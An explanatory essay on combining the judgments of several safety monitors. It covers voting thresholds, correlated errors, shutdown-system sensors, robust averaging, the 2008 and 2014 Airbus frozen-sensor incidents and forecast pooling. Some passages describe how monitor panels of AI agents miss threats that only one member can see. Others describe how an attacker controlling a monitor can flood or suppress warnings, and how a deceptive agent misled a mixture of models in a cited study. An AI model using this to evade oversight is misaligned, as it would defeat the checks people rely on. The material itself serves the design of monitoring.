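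Wald's sequential test, which Kallas describes, can also postpone the decision. It uses two thresholds and collects more evidence whenever the likelihood ratio falls between them. For a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1% and miss rate of 10%, the upper threshold is 0.9/0.01 = 90 and the lower is 0.1/0.99 = 0.101. Flags from the first two monitors give a ratio of 625, which raises an alarm. One early flag followed by six silences gives 0.44, so the test continues. The order of the results matters, because four silences in a row bring the ratio down to 0.068 and end the test before the fifth monitor runs, even if it would have raised a flag. Kallas warns that poor observations can also keep such a test from ever ending.

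### When only one monitor can see the threat

The previous calculation assumes that every monitor is equally likely to notice the harm. Suppose instead that only one of the seven can recognise this threat, and that it does so 90% of the time. The other six flag harmful records 2% of the time, the same rate at which they flag harmless ones.

The any-flag rule fails only if the specialist misses the threat and none of the others happens to flag it, so it detects 1 − 0.1 × 0.98⁶, or 91.1%, of such threats. The 2-of-7 rule requires a second flag, which can come only from a coincidental false alarm, so detection drops to 10.3%. Majority voting detects about one such threat in 7,000.

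The comparison is a little unfair, because the any-flag rule raises many more false alarms than 2-of-7. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) explains how to correct for this. If n monitors each raise false alarms independently at rate F, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, so each monitor needs a stricter setting as n grows. To match the 0.8% false-alarm rate of 2-of-7, the any-flag rule would need each monitor's own rate to fall from 2% to about 0.11%. If the monitors' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, this lowers an ordinary monitor's detection rate from 50% to 16% and the specialist's from 90% to 61%.

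| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection, seven duplicates | Detection, one specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 13.2% | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| Any-flag, stricter monitors | 0.8% | 70% | 61% |
| 2-of-7 | 0.8% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| Majority | 0.0005% | 50.0% | 0.01% |

At the same false-alarm rate, requiring two flags is clearly better when the monitors duplicate one another and far worse when one of them specialises. No threshold is right for both kinds of panel, so the designer has to know which kind it is, and cannot tell this from the number of monitors.

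If the designer knows which monitor is the specialist, the Chair-Varshney rule gives the six blind monitors a weight of zero and the specialist decides alone, with 90% detection and 2% false alarms. In practice, the type of threat is usually unknown beforehand. If there are seven equally common types and each monitor specialises in a different one, a lone flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 6.5, whereas in the panel of duplicates it reduced them. Silence from the other six is weak evidence of safety, because six of the seven monitors are unlikely to notice any given threat. A second flag only doubles the odds again. At a base rate of one in 1,000, acting on a lone flag is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 153 times as bad as a false alarm.

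*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports a test of the any-flag rule in which additional classifiers quickly became redundant. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 test cases. Adding Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, raised this to 48. A third classifier detected nothing that the other two had missed, and under this rule an extra classifier can never remove a false alarm. The sample was small, and the gain from the second classifier was only two detections.

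### Correlated flags

The any-flag rule misses a harmful record only when all seven monitors miss it, and its 99.2% detection rate assumes that they miss records independently. If half the harmful records are easy, with each monitor detecting 90% of them, and half are hard, with each detecting 10%, each monitor still detects 50% overall. But the any-flag rule then detects only 76% of harmful records and the 2-of-7 rule only 57%, while majority voting stays at 50%. Lowering the threshold still helps, but by much less than it would if the misses were independent.

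*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* proves that a committee requiring unanimous approval accepts bad items at a higher rate when its members are more correlated. It also proves that the limit correlated errors set on large majority votes holds for every other rule based on votes alone, if errors are correlated on both good and bad items.

In the example, two monitors' flags on harmful records have a correlation of 0.64, which is not extreme for language models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama models that judged how forecasting questions had turned out.

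Correlated false alarms have a different effect, which depends on the rule. Whatever the correlation, the any-flag rule's false-alarm rate lies between the highest rate of any member and the sum of all the rates, so for the seven monitors it is between 2% and 14%. If all seven raise false alarms on exactly the same harmless records, every k-of-n rule has a false-alarm rate of 2%. Compared with independent false alarms, this is better for the any-flag rule but worse for 2-of-7, which relies on false alarms rarely coinciding. Several monitors could easily raise a false alarm at once if, for example, an authorised security test looks like an attack.

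### A veto by four judges

A minority veto is a k-of-n rule in which fewer than half the members are enough to reject an item. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested one on feedback that language models had written for school students. The students had submitted 366 faulty Python programs, and 14 models each wrote comments to help the students find their mistakes. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found that about 7.5% of them were wrong or described code that did not exist.

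The judges accepted too many invalid comments. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they usually rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

Majority voting rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto by any four judges rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The lower threshold found more errors but still let through more than two thirds of them. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number, and a different panel or task could need a different one.

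They measured success mainly by how well each rule estimated the share of a model's comments that were valid. The largest error across the six models was 4.8 percentage points for majority voting and 2.8 for the veto. A small error in the share can hide many misjudged comments, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected comments cancel out. In 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the veto would catch 23, miss 52 and wrongly reject about 42 valid comments. It would misjudge 94 comments in total, yet its estimate of the valid share would be 93.5%, one point above the true 92.5%. A regression that corrected for each judge's bias reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but it estimates the share for a whole model and does not identify the invalid comments.

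A veto by a single judge could have caught at most 74% of the invalid comments, because all 14 judges missed the other 26%. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only 4.4%. A single-judge veto could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges correctly accepted 58%. (Some of that 42% may have lacked a usable label instead of drawing an objection.) Moving from four vetoes to one would then catch about 32 more invalid comments per 1,000 and reject up to 347 more valid ones. That is worth doing if letting a bad comment through does at least 11 times as much harm as discarding a good one, which is probably not the case for homework feedback but might be for a command that deletes a database.

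Missing answers mattered as much as the threshold. Before Jain and colleagues repaired most of the labels, 9.7% of the judgements had no usable label, often because a judge had not reproduced the comment or line number correctly. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid" and treated everything else as invalid, so each missing label counted as a vote against the comment. On the unrepaired data, its largest error was 14.8 points. The veto counted only explicit objections, and its largest error on the same data was 4.4 points. The majority rule's design would be dangerous in a safety monitor, because a judge that crashed would count as one that found no problem. Abdelkader and colleagues advise adjusting both the count of members and the threshold when reports are missing.

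### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Engineers of chemical plants and oil platforms have faced the same choice with physical sensors. An automatic shutdown system can fail dangerously, by not acting when it should, or trip spuriously, by shutting down a healthy plant. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives an example in which three transmitters measure the pressure in a pipeline, and the system acts when two of them read too high. It then signals two valves to close, either of which can stop the flow on its own. The same safety function uses two-out-of-three voting for its sensors and one-out-of-two for its valves.

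A k-of-n arrangement still works with up to n − k dangerous failures and avoids a spurious trip with up to k − 1 false activations. One-out-of-two therefore tolerates one dangerous failure but no false activations, while two-out-of-three tolerates one of each. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe the pattern for one-out-of-n systems as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

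Ye gives formulas for both kinds of failure. Let λ be the rate at which one channel fails dangerously without anyone noticing, T the time between tests, and β the share of failures that strike all channels at once from a common cause, such as a shared power supply or the same calibration mistake. The probability that the system does not work when the plant needs it is approximately

one-out-of-two: ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

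two-out-of-three: ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

The first term covers independent failures of two channels. It is three times as large for two-out-of-three, because three channels contain three pairs and the system fails if any pair fails. The second term covers common causes and is the same for both arrangements.

For spurious trips, let s be the rate of false activations per channel and R the time it takes to repair one. The system's trip rate is

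one-out-of-two: 2s

two-out-of-three: 6(1 − β)²s²R + βs

Suppose that λT is 0.02, each channel activates falsely once in ten years, and a repair takes 72 hours.

| | One-out-of-two | Two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when needed, no common causes | 0.013% | 0.040% |
| Fails when needed, β = 10% | 0.111% | 0.132% |
| Spurious trips, no common causes | one in 5 years | one in about 2,000 years |
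| Spurious trips, β = 10% | one in 5 years | one in 96 years |

One-out-of-two voting is three times as safe as two-out-of-three when there are no common causes of failure, but only about a fifth safer when they are included. Two-out-of-three still has 19 times fewer spurious trips, which makes the third sensor attractive. However, common causes account for about three quarters of its remaining dangerous failures and 96% of its remaining trips, and voting cannot reduce these. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* also attributes most spurious trips in sensors and control logic to common causes.

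Using a single β for every voting arrangement may also make two-out-of-three look better than it is. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a method that multiplies β by a different factor for each arrangement. Lundteigen and Rausand list the factor for two-out-of-three as 2.0, which would bring its spurious trips in the example to about one in 49 years.

Two-out-of-three voting suits the pipeline because all three transmitters measure the same pressure, so a lone high reading probably means a faulty transmitter. It would suit gas detectors spread across a large site much less well, since a small leak may reach only one of them. A lone warning from one of the seven monitors could likewise be an error or a real problem that the other six missed. But it is much harder to work out which problems a language model tends to miss than to see where a gas detector is installed.

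Plant engineers also consider harms from false alarms beyond lost production. Lundteigen and Rausand mention the stress that stopping and restarting puts on equipment and the danger of a false activation itself, such as an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Ye adds that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust, and that operators may then bypass the safety function, sometimes permanently. A seemingly cautious threshold can therefore end up detecting nothing.

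## Outlier rejection in redundant sensors and robust averages

Shutdown systems count yes-or-no signals, but many sensors report a number. A control system with three such sensors has to reduce their readings to one value, and designers often assume that a reading far from the others comes from a broken sensor.

Suppose three sensors report 4.0, 4.4 and 15.0 degrees. Mid-value selection takes the middle reading, 4.4, and would still take it if the third sensor read 90. The median extends this to any number of members, averaging the middle two when the number is even. A deviation rule excludes any sensor that differs from the rest by more than a set limit and averages the remaining readings. With a limit of 3 degrees, it drops the 15.0 and outputs 4.2. Some deviation rules exclude the sensor permanently, so the system can't go back to it if the other two turn out to be wrong. A trimmed mean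 discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest outputs, whatever their values, and averages the rest.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Krum in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) for distributed training, in which many computers each calculate an update to a shared model from their own data and a server combines the updates. Each update is a long list of numbers, so a set of updates has no obvious middle value. Krum assumes that at most f of the n updates are faulty or malicious. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then applies only the update with the lowest total.

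In the table, some of the seven monitors give a probability of harm of 0.95 and the rest give 0.02. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest outputs, the deviation rule excludes any output more than 0.2 from the median, and Krum allows for two bad members.

| Rule | One monitor at 0.95 | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.153 | 0.286 | 0.419 | 0.551 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.206 | 0.392 | 0.578 |
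| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Deviation rule | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With one monitor at 0.95, every rule except the mean gives exactly the output it would give if all seven had reported 0.02.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of members whose arbitrary reports can push the output to any value. A broken pressure gauge can report almost any value, unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1. The mean breaks down with one bad member out of n. The trimmed mean in the table breaks down with two out of seven, and the median with four. A rule that treats all members alike can't do much better than the median, because four bad members are already a majority of the seven. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of bad members, so a group of seven can include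 at most two.

A high breakdown point also means that more members have to detect a harm before the output changes. If a system raises the alarm when the median score of seven monitors reaches 0.5, at least four of them must score 0.5 or higher, which is equivalent to majority voting.

### Honest participants with unusual data

Federated learning is distributed training in which the data stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users. Suppose seven hospitals each send an update of two numbers. The first adjusts how the model recognises a common disease, and the second how it recognises a rare disease that only one hospital treats. Six hospitals send (1, 0) and the seventh sends (1, 5). Averaging the updates gives (1, 0.71), but Krum and the median of each number both give (1, 0). If later rounds look the same, the model never learns to recognise the rare disease, even though no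 hospital was dishonest or faulty.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) shows that robust rules can fail in this way without any attacker. "Byzantine" is the field's word for members that may send anything. In the paper's simplest example, the participants' updates alternate between +1 and −1, with one extra update of one kind. The mean is close to zero, but the median is whichever value is more common.

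Their remedy is to average the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule, which makes the inputs more alike. This helps when the differences are spread across many participants. It would not help the seventh hospital, because in groups of two or three, most averages would still have 0 as their second number. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no method can remove all the error when honest participants' data differ. The remaining error grows with the share of attackers and with the differences among the honest participants.

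### Two frozen sensors and a correct third

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand. Flight 888T was a check of the aircraft's systems before its return, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces long extracts from the BEA's final report.

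The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The flight computers therefore used the sensors to limit how far a pilot could raise the nose.

Three days before the flight, maintenance workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, electric heating warms the sensors' external vanes but not the inside of their housings. The water froze between 15:04 and 15:06 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet. Sensor 1 stopped at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 3.8 (the Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7), both normal values for cruising flight. The aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew, because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and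 angle.

About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate that its automatic protections would prevent a stall. The true angle of attack rose, but only the third sensor could still move with it. The computers were designed to discard a value that deviated from two others that agreed, so they rejected the correct one. Mid-value selection would have done no better, because with two sensors stuck at 3.8 and 4.2 degrees, the middle of the three readings can never exceed 4.2.

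The protections never activated. The cockpit display also falsely reassured the pilots, because the computers calculated its minimum speeds from the frozen angles, and those speeds fell as the aircraft slowed.

The stall warning sounded at 15:45:05, at 99 knots and 2,910 feet. The BEA concluded from the warning's timing that the third sensor was working then. The warning evidently did not need a second sensor to agree, so in effect the aircraft used an any-flag rule for its stall warning and outlier rejection for its protections. The correct minority reading therefore triggered the pilots' warning but not the protections, which could have acted automatically.

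The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But during the slowdown the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The flight controls then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and the crew did not react to a message to trim by hand. The nose rose to 57 degrees and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

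The BEA blamed the accident on the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, which the blocked sensors made impossible to complete safely. Outlier rejection was not the main cause. AINonline's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) also treats the improvisation as the main factor, because it raised the crew's workload so much that they missed the fault. Air traffic control had refused the manoeuvres the crew wanted, and they fitted the remaining checks in where they could. Airbus's manual for such flights specified 14,000 feet for the low-speed test, but the crew began it at about 4,000.

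The crew's programme of checks also listed the minimum speed for the aircraft's weight, and the aircraft slowed past it, at 107 knots, seven seconds before the stall warning. If the crew had stopped at that speed, they would have discovered before the aircraft stalled that the protections were not working. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that Airbus instructs crews in its manual to prepare for the possibility that the system under test may not work and to decide beforehand how they will end the test.

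### The same fault as a false alarm

Six years later, two frozen sensors caused the opposite error. On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao. The angle at which the stall protections activate falls as an aircraft flies faster, and at the A321's speed it was 4.2 degrees, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

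The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the captain regained level flight by holding the sidestick more than halfway back. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the computers rejected the third sensor's data because they differed from the other two sensors' data, and a failure message named the third sensor. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the unit that processed its data, which made no difference. They then looked at the individual readings and realised that the two sensors that agreed might be the frozen ones. The crew switched off one of the units connected to those sensors, which put the flight controls into a mode without the protection, and landed normally in Munich.

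The same rule therefore hid a true warning in 2008 and kept a false one going in 2014. The failure message also misled the people trying to help, because it presented the result of the comparison as a diagnosis.

Regulators have returned to the problem several times. *AD 2015-0135R3* (2015), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), warns that in the worst case pilots cannot stop such a descent even with the sidestick fully back. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring flight-control software that better detected blocked sensors, including several at once. In 2019, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, again cited blockages of multiple sensors and a need for better monitoring. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) then required another software change, this time for airspeed. Simulations had shown that two or three probes giving wrong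 speeds in the same range could make an aircraft unstable after take-off, though this had not happened on any flight. In the interim, the separate standby speed display had to be working, and pilots had to check their speed more carefully during take-off.

### Why no rule can always keep the right warning

It is tempting to look for a better rule, one that would keep the working sensor and still discard a broken one. Suppose that six monitors give 0.02 and the seventh gives 0.95. In one case, the record is harmful and only the seventh monitor can recognise that kind of harm. In the other, the record is harmless and the seventh monitor is broken, or an attacker controls it. The argument against a perfect rule has four premises:

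1. An aggregation rule depends only on the reports it receives, so the same reports always lead to the same output.
2. A fault can produce any value, and an attacker can choose any value, including the 0.95 that an honest specialist would give.
3. The other six monitors cannot recognise this harm, so they give the same outputs in both cases.
4. The right decision is an alarm in the first case and no alarm in the second.

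The first three premises imply that the rule gives the same output in both cases, and the fourth implies that this output is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that raises the alarm with probability q misses the harm with probability 1 − q in the first case and raises a false alarm with probability q in the second. The two error probabilities always add up to 1.

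Giving the specialist a larger weight does not avoid the conclusion either, because the specialist can break or come under an attacker's control. The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Members nominally blind to a harm may still respond to it slightly, and a sufficiently sensitive rule could use that response if it is larger than the ordinary variation in their scores.

The argument is about what a rule can guarantee, but a designer may be satisfied with a rule that is right most of the time. Suppose that one record in 10,000 contains a harm that only the seventh monitor can recognise. The monitor detects 90% of these harms and wrongly gives a score of 0.95 to one harmless record in 1,000. In a million records, it gives 90 true lone warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so a lone warning is true about 8% of the time. With these rates, a designer can compare how bad a miss is with how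 bad a false alarm is and choose the better policy.

An attacker undermines this calculation by changing the rates. If the system always investigates lone warnings, an attacker who controls one monitor can flood the system with them. If it always ignores them, the attacker only has to make sure that no more than one monitor notices the attack.

### Looking beyond a single round

Identical reports must produce identical outputs, so the rule can separate the two cases only if it also receives information that differs between them.

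One way to judge a lone warning is by the monitor's track record. Suppose the seventh monitor has disagreed with the rest 20 times before, and investigators found it right 12 of those times. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that its next lone warning is true is 13/22, or 59%. If it had never been right in those 20 disagreements, the chance would be 1/22, or 5%. These estimates require somebody to have investigated the earlier warnings. A system that always discards outliers never investigates them, so it doesn't collect the evidence that could show it should stop discarding them.

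Past reliability is also a poor predictor of sudden faults. Sensors 1 and 2 on Flight 888T would have had good records until the minute they froze. An attacker can also deliberately build a good record. One who lies in only 1% of rounds makes fewer errors than an honest monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate. Kallas covers schemes that isolate sensors with poor reputations, and models the contest between attacker and defender as a game because each side can adapt to the other.

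A sensor's recent readings can help reveal a fault even when nobody knows the correct value. On Flight 888T, the readings from two sensors stayed constant for 40 minutes while the aircraft descended from cruising altitude and slowed down, which would have moved a working vane. Comparing sensors cannot reveal this fault when two of them freeze together, but checking whether each reading still changes can. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, mention methods that monitor each signal for this kind of abnormal behaviour, but note that a frozen sensor is hard to notice during steady cruise, when the true angle barely changes.

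#### Measuring the same thing in a different way

Raab and Fezans, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), study checks that do not rely on the vanes agreeing with one another. One check calculates the angle from the motion measured by the aircraft's inertial system, which has no parts exposed to the weather. Another calculates it from the lift the wings must be producing. The difference between the vane's reading and the calculated angle is called a residual, and a large residual suggests the vane is wrong.

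The lift-based check would probably have exposed the frozen sensors on Flight 888T. During the last 35 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft stayed near 3,000 feet while slowing from 136 to 99 knots. Lift varies with the square of speed, so to carry the same weight at 99 knots, the wings needed a lift coefficient (136/99)² = 1.9 times as high. With the flaps unchanged, that requires a larger angle of attack, so the sensors' constant reading of 4.2 degrees could not have been right.

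The aircraft already made a similar comparison. One computer estimated its weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it independently by subtracting the fuel used from the take-off weight. When the two estimates diverged, the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the message did not suggest that a sensor was blocked. Albright's extracts record that the crew did not notice it.

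Independent measurements can also cause false alarms. The inertial calculation ignores the wind, so a rising current of 3 metres per second creates a difference of about 2.5 degrees for an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second, even when every sensor works. Rapid pitch changes also cause differences because the instruments sit at different points along the fuselage. This effect reached about 1 degree in one test manoeuvre with DLR's A320. Raab and Fezans therefore tested their checks on flights with healthy sensors and abrupt manoeuvres, where any alarm would be false.

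For monitors of AI agents, the counterpart would be a check of something other than the agent's record, such as the files it changed. A program that counts databases would detect a deletion that the record omits.

#### Checking before deciding

A system can respond to a lone warning by collecting more evidence. In the example with a million records, suppose it runs a follow-up check on each of the roughly 1,090 lone warnings, confirming 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It would confirm 81 true warnings and 50 false ones. Raising an alarm only for confirmed warnings would make 62% of alarms true, instead of 8%, but would miss nine more harms. The check must be able to recognise the harm, so asking one of the six blind monitors to look again would not help.

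There must also be enough time to investigate. The Lufthansa crew and the technicians needed more than half an hour to work out which sensors had frozen, and they had that time because the captain had the aircraft under control. The crew of Flight 888T had about a minute. A system that watches for irreversible actions may have to pause an action before investigating it, which makes every false alarm more disruptive.

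#### Asking members for reasons

A sensor gives only a reading, such as 15 degrees, but a language model can also identify the command it flagged as dangerous, giving people evidence they can check. In tests of AgentAuditor, comparing the models' reasoning recovered most of the correct minority answers in mathematics.

Unlike a faulty sensor, a deceptive language model can argue for its answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested the effect of deception in a mixture of agents, in which several complete language models answer a question, other models read their answers, and a last model writes the final response. Despite the similar name, this is unrelated to the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model. With six agents, the final responses had a length-corrected win rate of 49.2% against a reference model's responses. When one agent was instructed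 to mislead the others, the rate fell to 37.9%, which cancelled the whole benefit of combining models. On multiple-choice questions about long passages, the deceptive agent reduced accuracy by 48.5%.

Wolf and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with defences that needed no examples of known deception. Any defence that sets aside answers that disagree will also set aside an honest dissenter's answer. Reasons are most useful when they contain a claim whose truth doesn't depend on who makes it, such as "line 40 deletes the backup". An attacker can still make such a claim, but checking line 40 will show whether it is true.

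## Pooling probabilities in forecasting

Outlier rejection protects an average by leaving some members out. Forecasters usually want a combined probability that draws on every member, and they have two standard formulas for it. The linear pool is the arithmetic average of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds and turns the result back into a probability:

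ln(pool/(1 − pool)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Some forecasters take the median of the probabilities instead. Many then extremize the pooled value, which means pushing it towards the nearer of 0 and 1. They usually do this by multiplying its log-odds by a factor d greater than 1.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a meteorologist who has to give the governor of Florida one probability that a hurricane will hit Miami. Three equally trusted weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The table applies each rule, with equal weights, to those forecasts and to the seven monitors' probabilities (six of 0.02 and one of 0.95).

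| Rule | Three hurricane models | Seven monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.350 | 0.153 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.307 | 0.051 |
| Median | 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Logarithmic pool, d = 2 | 0.164 | 0.003 |

For the monitors, the choice of formula changes the pooled probability of harm by a factor of about 50. With d = 2, the pooled probability is lower than any single monitor's.

The pools also differ in how they treat a member that is certain or nearly so. If the seventh monitor gave 1 instead of 0.95, the linear pool would rise only to 0.16. The logarithmic pool reaches 0.20 when that monitor gives 0.999999 and 1 when it gives exactly 1, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. The same property lets one member veto a warning. If six monitors give 0.95 and the seventh gives exactly 0, the linear pool is 0.81 and the logarithmic pool is 0. A program that rounds a small probability down to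 0.00 could therefore cancel the warnings of the other six monitors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention in which any 0 makes the pool 0, unless another member gives 1, which makes the pool 0.5.

A near-veto can be the right outcome. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed a probability of 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 95%. This much influence is justified when the member giving the very low probability has checked, but a monitor that cannot recognise a harm may give the same low probability without having checked anything.

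### Why averages are too cautious

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains extremizing with two coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees a flip that comes up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so it doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters say 2/3.

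If they watched the same flip, the combined probability should stay at 2/3. If they watched separate flips, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the combined probability should be 4/5. Both pools and the median give 2/3 either way. No formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both cases, because the forecasts are identical.

Multiplying the log-odds by 2 gives exactly 4/5. Neyman notes that when n members' evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct method is to add up how far each member's log-odds have moved from the shared prior. With a prior of 1/2, that means extremizing the logarithmic pool with d = n. Small changes to the problem change the factor. In Neyman's own coin example, two forecasters each see a separate flip of a coin with unknown bias land heads, then predict its next flip. They also say 2/3 each, but the right combination is 3/4, because the flips are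 evidence about the bias and only indirectly about the next flip.

Averages are too cautious even when every member is well calibrated, meaning that events a member gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ is uncalibrated and lies too close to the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the proof from probabilities to forecasts of any quantity.

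In the two-coin example, a forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and gives a probability of 0 that it is two-headed. When the forecasters watch separate flips and both see heads, their average is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed 80% of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, their average is 1/3, but the coin is never two-headed. In both cases the average is too close to the base rate of 1/2.

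Satopää and Ungar also give a more general reason. The more a forecaster knows, the more their calibrated forecasts vary from case to case, so a pool that combines several members' knowledge should vary at least as much as its most variable member. An average never varies more than that member. They find the same fault in the median, which smooths out errors but does not combine evidence.

### Which way to push

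Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving the average forecast away from the base rate. The common rule instead pushes it towards the nearer of 0 and 1, which treats 1/2 as the starting point and is wrong for rare events. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in some region and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The common rule lowers this forecast, but Satopää and Ungar point out that the forecasters have seen evidence *for* rain, so the pooled forecast should be higher than 30%.

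Neyman gives a version of the logarithmic pool that does this:

log-odds of pool = log-odds of base rate + sum of wᵢ × (log-odds of member i − log-odds of base rate)

Weights of 2/n correspond to d = 2. For the seven monitors, the result depends almost entirely on the base rate:

| Base rate of harm | Pooled probability, d = 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.026 |
| 2% | 0.126 |
| 0.1% | 0.746 |

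The first row is the common rule. At a base rate of 2%, the six scores of 0.02 reflect no evidence from the record, so only the seventh monitor provides any. Adding the evidence in full, which would be justified if the monitors were independent, gives 0.95, the seventh monitor's own probability. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a score of 0.02 is a twentyfold increase, so all seven monitors provide some evidence of harm.

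This makes the choice of base rate more important than the choice of pool. But the calculation is valid only if the monitors' probabilities are calibrated and start from the same base rate. If a language model gives 0.02 to anything that looks ordinary, that number is not evidence of harm, and a pool that treated it as evidence would constantly raise false alarms.

### When the pool should be less confident

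Extremizing assumes that members know different things. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) examines cases where members share information that the person combining their forecasts has not seen. One of its models concerns borrowers who may default on loans. Suppose two experts start out considering every default rate equally plausible, and each then sees two past loans. One sees two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default. The other sees one default and one repayment and gives it a 50% chance. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

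If the experts saw four different loans, three defaulted, and the correct combined probability is 4/6, or 67%. If both experts saw one of the same loans, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. Two of the three loans then defaulted, and the correct combined probability is 3/5, or 60%. The average counts the shared default twice. Correcting for this moves the pooled probability back towards the base rate, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing.

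They recommend including the base rate in the formula and letting data determine how far to push the combined forecast. They tested their method by combining three statistical models' forecasts for about 1.06 million mortgages, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The method was more accurate than the existing pools, which either assumed a base rate of 1/2 or left the base rate out. Defaults and defects are uncommon, but serious harm by an AI agent is likely to be much rarer.

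Monitors that read the same record share most of their information, so extremizing their six low scores away from 1/2 counts much of the same evidence again. (Surprisingly popular voting corrects a similar double counting.) But if the seventh monitor detects something the other six cannot, it has private evidence, even though all seven read the same text. The pool should then discount the six monitors' evidence and count the seventh's in full, which a single factor d cannot do.

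### Results from forecasting tournaments

Tournaments usually rank forecasts by the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

Extremizing has a good record with human forecasters. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a logarithmic pool with one adjustable factor in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* and tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. According to Neyman, a factor of about 2 worked well on real forecasts, and logarithmic pools typically beat linear ones. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that a factor from Neyman's theoretical work also performed well on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

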